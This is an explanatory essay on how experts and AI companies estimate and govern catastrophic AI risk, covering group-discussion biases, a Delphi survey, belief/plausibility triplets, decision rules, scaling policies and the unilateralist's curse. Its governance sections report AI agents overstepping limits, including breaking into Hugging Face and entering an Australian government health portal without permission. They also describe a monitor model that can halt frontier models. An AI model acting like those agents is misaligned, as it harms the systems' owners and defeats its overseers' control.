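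Trained professionals also tend to focus on information they all share. In *Diagnosing groups* (1998), Larson, Christensen and colleagues had teams of three physicians diagnose two invented cases. The teams were more likely to mention facts that everyone had read, and mentioned them sooner. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), groups across 65 such studies discussed much more shared than unshared information, and were far less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. *HiddenBench* (2025) reports that groups of AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed in the same way.

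The facts a group neglects are often the ones that matter. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and the quality of the decision depended only on how much information known to just one member came up. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that groups that shared more information performed better. But the British Psychological Society notes, from the same analysis, that groups that talked more tended to share less of what only one member knew.

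Part of the reason may be social. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that people seem more capable to each other when they mention things the others already know. Experts, leaders and other high-status members have less need to impress, so they share more of what only they know. A junior tester with a worrying result may therefore be the least likely to mention it.

These experiments exaggerate how often groups fail, because the psychologists arranged the facts so that the obvious choice was wrong. When the shared facts point to the right choice, a group loses little by repeating them. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* also suggests that groups may overlook less information if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. People discussing whether AI will cause a catastrophe have no such answer available.

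Mistakes that nobody else can correct are a particular problem for AI. If only a company's staff know how a model behaved in a private test, outsiders can't notice that the staff have misread it. Most experts can't see the private data that METR's researchers saw at Anthropic, so they can't notice if it has been misread.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The Delphi method is meant to give experts the benefits of discussion without a meeting. They answer questions alone, then see everyone's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity should reduce the influence of status, and writing the reasons down leaves a record.

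Saeri and colleagues used this method for the 24 groups of AI risks, in three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on other experts' recommendations, and 163 took part. The other 109 experts volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. About 79% of the experts were from North America or Europe, and only nine worked for a frontier lab.

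The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage that is harder to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

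They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts who rated it | No new measures (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
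| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Races between developers | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic measures, five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones fell by 8 points, to 9%.

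The experts also rated how vulnerable people and organisations are to each risk, and who is responsible for dealing with it. They thought AI users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI, governments and other regulators were the most responsible. They agreed far more on extreme ratings than on middling ones. Their ratings met the study's standard for consensus in 81% of cases where the typical answer was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable".

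On a separate question, all 272 participants chose up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but no more than 27% chose any one risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for worry but 20th for severity, which only people with relevant expertise had rated. The two questions differ, so this gap doesn't show that people without that expertise worry too much.

### What the three rounds can and can't show

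The main attraction of a Delphi study is that people can learn from each other between rounds. In the second and third rounds, experts saw charts of the group's earlier answers, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. Saeri and colleagues don't report how far the ratings moved from one round to the next, so readers can't tell whether exchanging reasons changed many minds or whether people drifted towards the middle of the chart. The data are public, so other researchers could work this out.

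The exchange itself could make the experts' errors more similar. In an example from the study, an AI-written summary of their reasoning about misaligned AI appears above 12 comments. Everyone who reads such a summary sees the same selection of arguments, just as all four students had read some of the same facts. The experts can still open the original comments, so a fact known to one of them has a better chance of reaching the others than in an ordinary meeting.

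The 95% intervals are also easy to misread. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly resampling the experts' answers, so they show how much the average might change if the study had included other, similar experts. An error that all such experts share would not widen the intervals. The range of 16.9–26.4% is therefore a fairly precise estimate of this kind of expert's opinion, but a much weaker guide to the actual chance of a catastrophe.

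Nobody can simply combine the 24 probabilities either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If one disaster would count under several headings, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest for any single risk. The survey had no question about the combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high one.

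They acknowledge other weaknesses too. Their description of "pragmatic" measures was so brief that experts may have imagined quite different policies. The categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone design a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows of the table. The severity scale has no place for a loss of $50 billion, which falls between "severe" and "catastrophic". It also treats a million deaths as equal to a lasting worldwide dictatorship, though some people would consider the dictatorship far worse.

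### Why the figures are so much higher than forecasters'

Participants in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi experts' estimate of 21% for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times higher. The most obvious reason is that the tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study counted a million deaths, a large financial loss or the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

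The Delphi figures should have been lower because they cover only five years, while most questions about p(doom) cover about 75. A 21% chance in every five-year period would make a catastrophe by 2100 about 97% likely. So the five-year horizon makes the gap between the Delphi figures and the forecasters' estimates to 2100 harder to explain.

Some of this is probably due to who answered. Specialists who choose to join a study of AI risk are likely to worry more than those who don't, and each of them rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues accept that their experts may be less accurate than people with a track record in forecasting, but say that generalists don't know enough to compare 24 technical risks.

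The Delphi figures are ordinary averages, while the long-range figures from forecasting panels are usually medians. This difference matters because the Delphi experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. Asking people to spread 100 points over five boxes may also lead them to put a few in each, which could be one reason the experts gave even exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Earlier surveys found that changing the answer format can enormously change the public's estimates.

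The study doesn't separate these effects. Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that standard is loose enough to count 2% and 20% as consistent. Researchers would have to ask specialists and superforecasters the same question, with the same threshold, deadline and format, to find out how much the choice of people matters.

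### More accurate, or only more confident

Agreement is strong evidence only when people reach it separately. Suppose ten people are each right 60% of the time, and all ten give the same answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand. If they judged independently, the odds that they are right are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. Someone who sees ten signatures on a letter can't tell from them whether the signers judged independently.

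Discussion can improve each person's judgement while making everyone's judgement more alike, because people who hear each other's evidence end up relying on the same sources. That is a gain when the evidence is good, and a group that has shared everything may come close to a single, very well-informed judge. But outsiders should then count the group as one judge, even if it has ten members. Stasser and Titus expected that people who already had the same facts might leave a discussion more confident without having learned anything.

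Groups can keep both advantages by recording everyone's estimates before and after the discussion. Someone can then compare the two sets to see whether people changed their estimates because they learned a new fact or because they saw what the others thought.

A group comes closest to Condorcet's conditions when its members gather evidence separately, as when several doctors each run their own test for a virus. For AI, separate teams could test whether a model helps novices with a difficult laboratory task, each using its own participants and methods. If the teams agreed, that would be stronger evidence than another hundred opinions about one team's result, though they could all still be wrong if novices behave differently outside a laboratory.

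## How can anyone decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

Separate teams may need months to test whether a model helps novices, and a company or government may have to decide before the teams finish. If it asks experts for a probability of catastrophe instead, their answers can differ by a factor of 250.

The distinction between risk and uncertainty goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker whose bottles burst at a steady rate faces only risk and can treat the losses as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no such record and must rely on judgement. Knight noticed that people in that position estimate both how the venture will turn out and how far they can trust that estimate. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes wrote that nobody could calculate a probability for things such as a European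 war or the price of copper in twenty years.

A stated p(doom) is only the first of Knight's two estimates. It leaves out how much the person trusts it.

### A die with three unseen sides

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests a way to state both. He starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and he asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

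You know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief in a star, the share that the evidence supports, is 1/6, or 17%. Up to four sides could have a star, the one you saw and the three you didn't, so the Plausibility of a star, the share that the evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6, or 67%. If you assume the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, the probability of a star is 1/3.

Lohn records the evidence as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Turning over another side would reduce the ignorance, and once you had seen all six, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

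### What an estimate of 25% can mean

In the 2023 debate between sceptics and people concerned about AI, the concerned group began with a median estimate of 25%. Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N), so many triplets give 25%. The table shows two of them, along with a third triplet that an expert might mean when using "probability" loosely.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | What the expert means |
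|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | I know all I need to know, and most of it points to safety |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | I know almost nothing, and slightly more of it points to safety |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | I have some evidence of danger and none of safety |

A minister should respond differently to each of these experts, because more research would hardly change the first expert's mind but could completely change the second's.

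The sceptics could even have had the same Belief in catastrophe as the concerned group. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 25%. The two groups would then disagree only about how strong the evidence of safety was. Lohn doubts this was the case, because the groups reasoned from such different precedents, but nobody asked them for triplets.

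Oddly, Lohn's formula gives 0.25/(0.25 + 0), or 100%, for the third expert, and would give the same result for someone with one faint reason to worry and no reason not to. Analysts could instead split the ignorance evenly between danger and safety. That gives 62.5% for the third expert, but changes the second expert's 25% to 49.9% and the chance of a star to 42%. Triplets show how much an expert doesn't know, but they don't determine what probability to assign to that ignorance.

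### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. To combine their judgments, an analyst multiplies each part of one expert's triplet (catastrophe, safety and ignorance) by each part of the other's. A product counts towards catastrophe if both parts are catastrophe, or if one is catastrophe and the other is ignorance. The same rule applies to safety. Ignorance multiplied by ignorance counts as ignorance, and catastrophe multiplied by safety counts as conflict.

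Analysts disagree about what to do with the conflict. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest so that the total is 1 again. The analyst must also decide whether the experts meant the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance or as evidence of safety. A third option is to count the remainder as evidence of safety but trust each expert only 30%, which changes the first triplet from [0.15, 0.85, 0] to [0.045, 0.255, 0.7].

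| What the analyst assumes about the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence of safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All evidence of safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence of safety, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence of safety, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence of safety, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

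The experts' estimates are only five points apart, but the combined Belief ranges from 3% to 32%, so the analyst's assumptions affect it more than the estimates do.

Dempster's and Yager's rules are for experts with independent evidence, which AI experts often don't have. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, in which the analyst multiplies the matching parts of the two triplets, takes the square roots and scales the results to add up to 1. The combined figures lie between the two experts' figures, as an average would.

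Lohn admits that these rules can give strange results. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the tumour becomes certain because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Yager's rule assigns nearly all the weight to ignorance, which seems much more sensible.

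The numbers in a triplet are also guesses, and experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication, and the practical advice is modest. Policymakers should keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against it. They should interpret the answers carefully, because Plausibility is high for anything that nobody has studied. High Plausibility may be a good reason for research, but whether it justifies delaying a product depends on what would be lost by the delay.

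### Release or wait?

Suppose a company has built a new model and can either release it now or spend six months testing it. The model is either safe or dangerous. The points below are invented and measure the good or harm to everyone, not only to the company.

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −100 |
| Wait and test | 6 | −5 |

Waiting loses 4 points if the model is safe, because people get its benefits later. If the model is dangerous, testing prevents most of the harm.

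Neither option is better in both cases. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that nearly all researchers would reject an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Beyond that, there are several reasonable ways to choose, but no single best one.

The **expected value** of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If the chance of danger is *p*, releasing is worth 10 − 110*p* and waiting is worth 6 − 11*p*. They are equal when *p* is 4/99, or about 4%. Above that, the company should wait.

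Under the **worst-case rule**, the company chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −100 for releasing and −5 for waiting, so the company should wait.

One rule is to choose the option with the **smallest maximum regret**, where regret is the gap between the result you get and the best you could have had. If the model is safe, releasing has no regret and waiting has a regret of 4. If it is dangerous, waiting has no regret and releasing has a regret of 95. Waiting has the smaller maximum regret, so by this rule the company should wait.

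Only expected value requires a probability, and even there the company needs to know only whether it is above or below 4%.

| Chance of danger | Value of releasing | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 5.9 | Release |
| 5% | 4.5 | 5.5 | Wait |
| 20% | −12 | 3.8 | Wait |
| 50% | −45 | 0.5 | Wait |

Before trying to settle a dispute about p(doom), it makes sense to find out whether the answer would change anyone's decision. Two people whose estimates are 5% and 50% differ tenfold but agree that the company should wait. Two people at 1% and 20% disagree about what to do, although their estimates are fewer percentage points apart.

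The break-even chance of danger is the regret of waiting if the model is safe, divided by the sum of that regret and the regret of releasing if the model is dangerous. The worse the danger, the smaller the chance needed to justify waiting. If releasing a dangerous model scored −1,000, the break-even chance would be 0.4%, and at −10,000 it would be 0.04%. In the 2023 debate, the sceptics ended at 0.12% and the concerned participants at 20%. At −1,000, the sceptics would release the model and the concerned participants would wait, but at −10,000 both groups would wait.

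The philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a similar idea in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which criticises a *Nature* editorial that called talk of existential risk from AI "fearmongering". He argues that dismissing a possible disaster requires far stronger evidence than urging others to take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm.

Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the boosters had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. If losing a shuttle was a thousand times as bad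 as a short delay, launching was worthwhile only if the risk was below about 0.1%. That threshold lies between the two estimates, so the right decision depended on which one NASA believed. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

### Does every choice imply a probability?

Many statisticians see no need for rules that avoid probabilities. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures a person's own confidence, so anyone can give one. A company that waits acts as if the chance of danger were above 4%, and one that releases acts as if it were below. Refusing to state a probability only hides it from people who might object. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected value with some set of probabilities.

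Stating the probability can also expose inconsistent decisions. Suppose an official tells the company to wait but refuses to buy a defence that costs 1 point and would save 50 if the model were dangerous. The defence is worth buying if the chance of danger is above 2%. The official is acting as if the chance were above 4% when telling the company to wait and below 2% when refusing the defence.

But a choice doesn't imply a single probability. Someone who waits may think the chance is 5% or 50%, or only that it is somewhere above 4%. Sensible people also break Savage's conditions. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because the chance of red in the unknown urn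 would have to be below one half when red wins and above one half when black wins. Strict Bayesians call this a mistake, while others think it reasonable to prefer known odds.

Dominitz and Manski object to Bayesian methods when nobody has a credible basis for the starting probabilities. When many people refuse to answer a survey, for example, an analyst can assign probabilities to what they would have said, but the precise result may be based on little more than a guess. Manski calls this kind of unfounded precision "incredible certitude". The objection applies even more strongly to p(doom), which nobody can check the way a pollster can check an election forecast a few days later.

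The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) examines how a person should interpret evidence without knowing how it arose. The person chooses the belief with the smallest maximum regret, and so arrives at a probability without starting from one. The Bayesians are right that people should write down what their choice assumes. But people can write it as a range of probabilities, which is enough to decide when the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point.

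The expert whose triplet was [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives a decision maker a single probability to use, 25%. The expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] could defend any probability from 0.1% to 99.7%, a range too wide to help. Someone advised only by that expert would have to decide by comparing worst cases or regret. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as limits on probability, especially after an analyst has combined experts who conflict.

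### When caution forbids everything

Suppose the company can also cancel the model, which scores 0 whether or not the model is dangerous. Waiting could end in −5, so under the worst-case rule, the company should now cancel, even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Almost any useful product could do some harm, so a company that always followed this rule would release almost nothing. The rule also gives no guidance if cancelling the model might mean missing a cure for an equally deadly epidemic, because every option then has the same worst case.

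The problem also arises outside examples with invented numbers. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that link the climate and the economy, concludes that worst-case decisions are often too conservative. *Learning Against Nature* rejects the worst-case rule as trivial and uses regret instead, because regret penalises ignoring evidence that might have been valuable.

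Minimizing the largest regret again leads to a more moderate choice, which is to wait. The best possible score if the model is dangerous is now 0, so the largest regret is 100 for releasing, 10 for cancelling and 5 for waiting. To maximize expected value, the company should release the model if the chance of danger is below about 4%, cancel it if the chance is above about 55%, and wait if it is in between.

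But regret has a problem of its own, because an option the company would never choose can change its decision. If the company considers a fourth option, a huge programme of defences that scores −20 if the model is safe and 6 if it is dangerous, the best score in the dangerous case rises to 6. The largest regret for waiting then becomes 11, while the largest for cancelling stays at 10. The company should now cancel, although the new option has a regret of 30. One partial remedy is to repeat the calculation with different lists of options and distrust an answer that depends on including an option nobody wants.

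People can also limit the worst case to disasters for which someone can describe a mechanism and point to some evidence. That would exclude many far-fetched stories but keep, for example, an AI agent breaking into other companies' computers, which has already happened. Deciding which disasters qualify would still take judgement.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Another approach is robust decision-making, which researchers at the think tank RAND developed for long-term planning. Without first agreeing on a forecast, planners calculate how a plan would do in many possible futures and look for what the bad results have in common. Then they change the plan and try again, until they have one that does tolerably well in most futures.

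The choice between releasing a model and waiting can be worked out by hand. Suppose the chance that the model is dangerous could be 1%, 5%, 20% or 50%, and releasing a dangerous model could score −20, −100 or −1,000. A rival may or may not release a similar model first. If the model is safe, waiting scores 6 without a rival release and 0 with one. These possibilities combine into 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 futures. A plan is tolerable in a given future if its expected value is within 5 points of the best plan's.

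| Plan | Tolerable in | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 12 of 24 futures | 495.5 points |
| Wait and test for six months | 21 of 24 | 9.75 |
| Run a shorter test | 24 of 24 | 4.85 |

Waiting fails in the three futures where a rival moves first and the danger is both unlikely and fairly mild. A shorter test might avoid this because it would finish before the rival moves, though it would catch fewer problems. If the shorter test scores 5 when the model is safe and −10 when the model is dangerous, it is tolerable in every future, although it is the best plan in only four.

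The 24 futures aren't equally likely, so "21 of 24" is not a probability. Adding a dozen futures with no real danger would make releasing look much better. The method mainly helps people find out when a plan would fail, which they can often discuss more productively than whether the danger is 5% or 50%.

Climate researchers have done this on a much larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes 100 versions of a climate-economy model, built from the published literature. They reflect disagreements among economists about, for example, how the parts of such a model should work. The researchers derived candidate policies from these versions, tested each policy across a range of possible futures and looked for the one with the smallest maximum regret. Accounting for the disagreements favored faster cuts in carbon dioxide emissions.

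They used averages for uncertain numbers within each model but put no probabilities on which model was right. That seems a sensible compromise that AI planners could copy. But all 100 models came from published work, so a possibility that no economist had written about could not affect the result. Dominitz and Manski note that decision theory generally deals only with "known unknowns", because someone has to list the possibilities first.

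### Too early or too late

Test results are useful only if they arrive in time, and for AI they often don't. Anthropic (2026) gives biological weapons as an example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

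This is the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, and it affects their own work. Nine months after the first *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an extra update because AI was advancing too fast for a yearly report to track (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

The choice looks easy in the payoff table because acting too early loses 4 points and acting too late loses 95, but a real measure taken too early can lose more than 4, especially if it is hard to reverse. The case for acting early is strong when a measure is easy to undo, such as a few months of testing, and much less clear for a permanent ban.

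### Deciding in advance

One way to handle the dilemma is to decide how to respond to evidence before it arrives. AI companies call this an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model can give novices meaningful help with making biological weapons, the company must add stronger security and monitoring. People who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can still agree on what a model must be able to do before the company acts. They can also agree before anyone knows which product the rule will delay.

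Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of the frameworks are about weapons, hacking and AI that acts on its own. The companies committed to different responses. At the level each calls "critical", OpenAI promised to halt development until its safeguards were good enough, and Meta promised to stop development. Microsoft promised further review and safeguards for models it rates "high" or "critical".

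OpenAI had to apply its rule last August, when it tested Astra, a model still in development, and concluded that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI later explained that these safeguards had to stop criminals from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own, including inside the company.

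In late September OpenAI held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against the chance of unauthorised behaviour. Jain's quoted explanation for the delay includes no probability.

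A company that acts when it can't rule out a dangerous ability is acting on Plausibility. If it waits until tests have demonstrated the ability, it is acting on Belief. The gap between the two is wide when ignorance is large. A rule based on Plausibility will produce more false alarms than one based on Belief, but it will less often come too late. If a false alarm loses 4 points and a late response loses 95, Plausibility is the better trigger.

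Thresholds have proved harder to use than their designers hoped. Anthropic, which published the first policy based on them in September 2023, says it found them "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Several times its models clearly came close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it, so it added the safeguards anyway. The policy also encouraged Anthropic to build better filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first one.

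In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. It kept its existing safeguards and committed to publishing a report on the risks every three to six months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that they were dismayed at first but came to see the change more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think it is better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise that nobody will carry out, though they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises.

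Anthropic made the change partly because the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Doing so could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. When test results are ambiguous, that incentive can determine whether the company declares a threshold crossed.

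## Can one person or one company be left to manage the danger?

When test results are ambiguous, somebody still has to decide whether a model goes ahead, and at Anthropic two people make that decision. Under the July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft a report on the risks of its models and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can continue. Afterwards, they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees whose job is to hold the company to its public mission.

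The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already create. This exception is sensible because a company can nearly always argue that its rivals would do the same anyway. The board must also approve changes to the policy.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which is now being rewritten, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one American company is responsible for complying with California's AI law,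 and the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for the purposes of European law.

More people can stop a model than can start one. In August OpenAI gave its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert was a false alarm, and expected them to pause the activity if they couldn't. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central system that can now also halt a model's output, within 35 seconds. A second model watches each frontier model in training and can order the halt. If the central system fails, no model can run until the system is working again. Spreading the power to stop models this widely makes sense when a mistaken stop loses a few hours and a mistaken start could do lasting harm.

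### Reasons to put one person in charge

One person with authority can act quickly. OpenAI stopped its frontier models in some research clusters immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and a committee of governments could hardly have acted as fast. The public can also hold a named decision-maker responsible, and the board can dismiss them. The people running a company see results that nobody outside it has seen.

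The need for speed is a much better reason to let one person stop a model than to let one person release it, because the main reason to hurry a release is competition. Inside knowledge also has limits, since a chief executive who signs a risk report has usually read a summary of other people's tests and must trust them, much as Hardwig's layperson trusts an expert.

Insiders may also be slow to share what they know. Australian officials said an OpenAI agent got into a government health-statistics portal in June without permission. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company took "way too long to inform the Government", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

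### When everyone contributed and nobody answers

Without a single person in charge, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands". *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) explains that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them.

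Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a model gave dangerous laboratory advice in 2 of 200 trials, and records this in an appendix. A colleague who has to fit forty tests onto one page leaves the result out because the rate is low. The chief executive reads the page and approves the release, and a criminal later uses similar advice from the model to make a poison.

People usually count as responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it, nobody forced them, and they knew what they were doing. The tester reported the result and didn't release anything. The colleague didn't know the page would decide the matter, and the chief executive didn't know about the two trials. If all these excuses hold, the case is what Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void, in which people together cause an outcome that none of them is responsible for. They distinguish this from fragmented responsibility,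 in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

Thompson thought that people usually blame either whoever is at the top or the whole organisation, and he found both responses unsatisfactory. He preferred to look at what each person did and intended. The excuses in the example then look weaker. The chief executive could easily have asked for a list of every dangerous answer, however rare, and not asking was a choice. A post such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps because it makes someone responsible for asking.

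AI systems now do some of the work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's in-house AI research and development that its AI systems did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. If an AI agent had written the one-page summary, there would be nobody to question about the omission unless the company had made whoever accepted the summary responsible for it. Bodkin and colleagues include the same rule in their proposed comprehension audits.

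### When any one company can go ahead

Having a responsible person at every company would not be enough if several companies could each cause the same harm. Suppose an act would be harmful overall, such as training a model that nobody could control. Each company assesses the act separately and wants to go ahead only if it would benefit everyone. Each has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that it would.

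If each company has a probability *p* of misjudging the act and going ahead, it holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If their mistakes are independent, all *n* companies hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this probability when *p* is 5%.

| Companies able to act | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
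| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, nobody is greedy or biased, and the companies' average estimate may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic company decides what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse". Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

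Their clearest historical example is Australia's rabbits. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had hardly any wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Under the same formula, one careful company reduces the danger only slightly. If one of the five companies never made this mistake, the chance of the harmful act would fall from 23% to 19%. If all five halved their error rate, from 5% to 2.5%, it would fall to 12%.

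Real companies' mistakes are probably not independent. If all five relied on the same evidence and were always wrong together, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 5%, and adding more companies would not raise it. If their mistakes never coincided, the chance would be 25%. So the shared errors that make a survey of experts less useful also weaken the curse. But companies earn money by going ahead, which probably makes each of them more likely to misjudge the danger than a disinterested party would be.

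Under Anthropic's policy, the company's promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise when a careless competitor is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

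### When any one party can say no

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken party can block a beneficial act. If all five parties must agree to such an act and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the same formula gives a 23% chance that at least one will block it. The next table compares three ways for five parties to decide, if each is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent.

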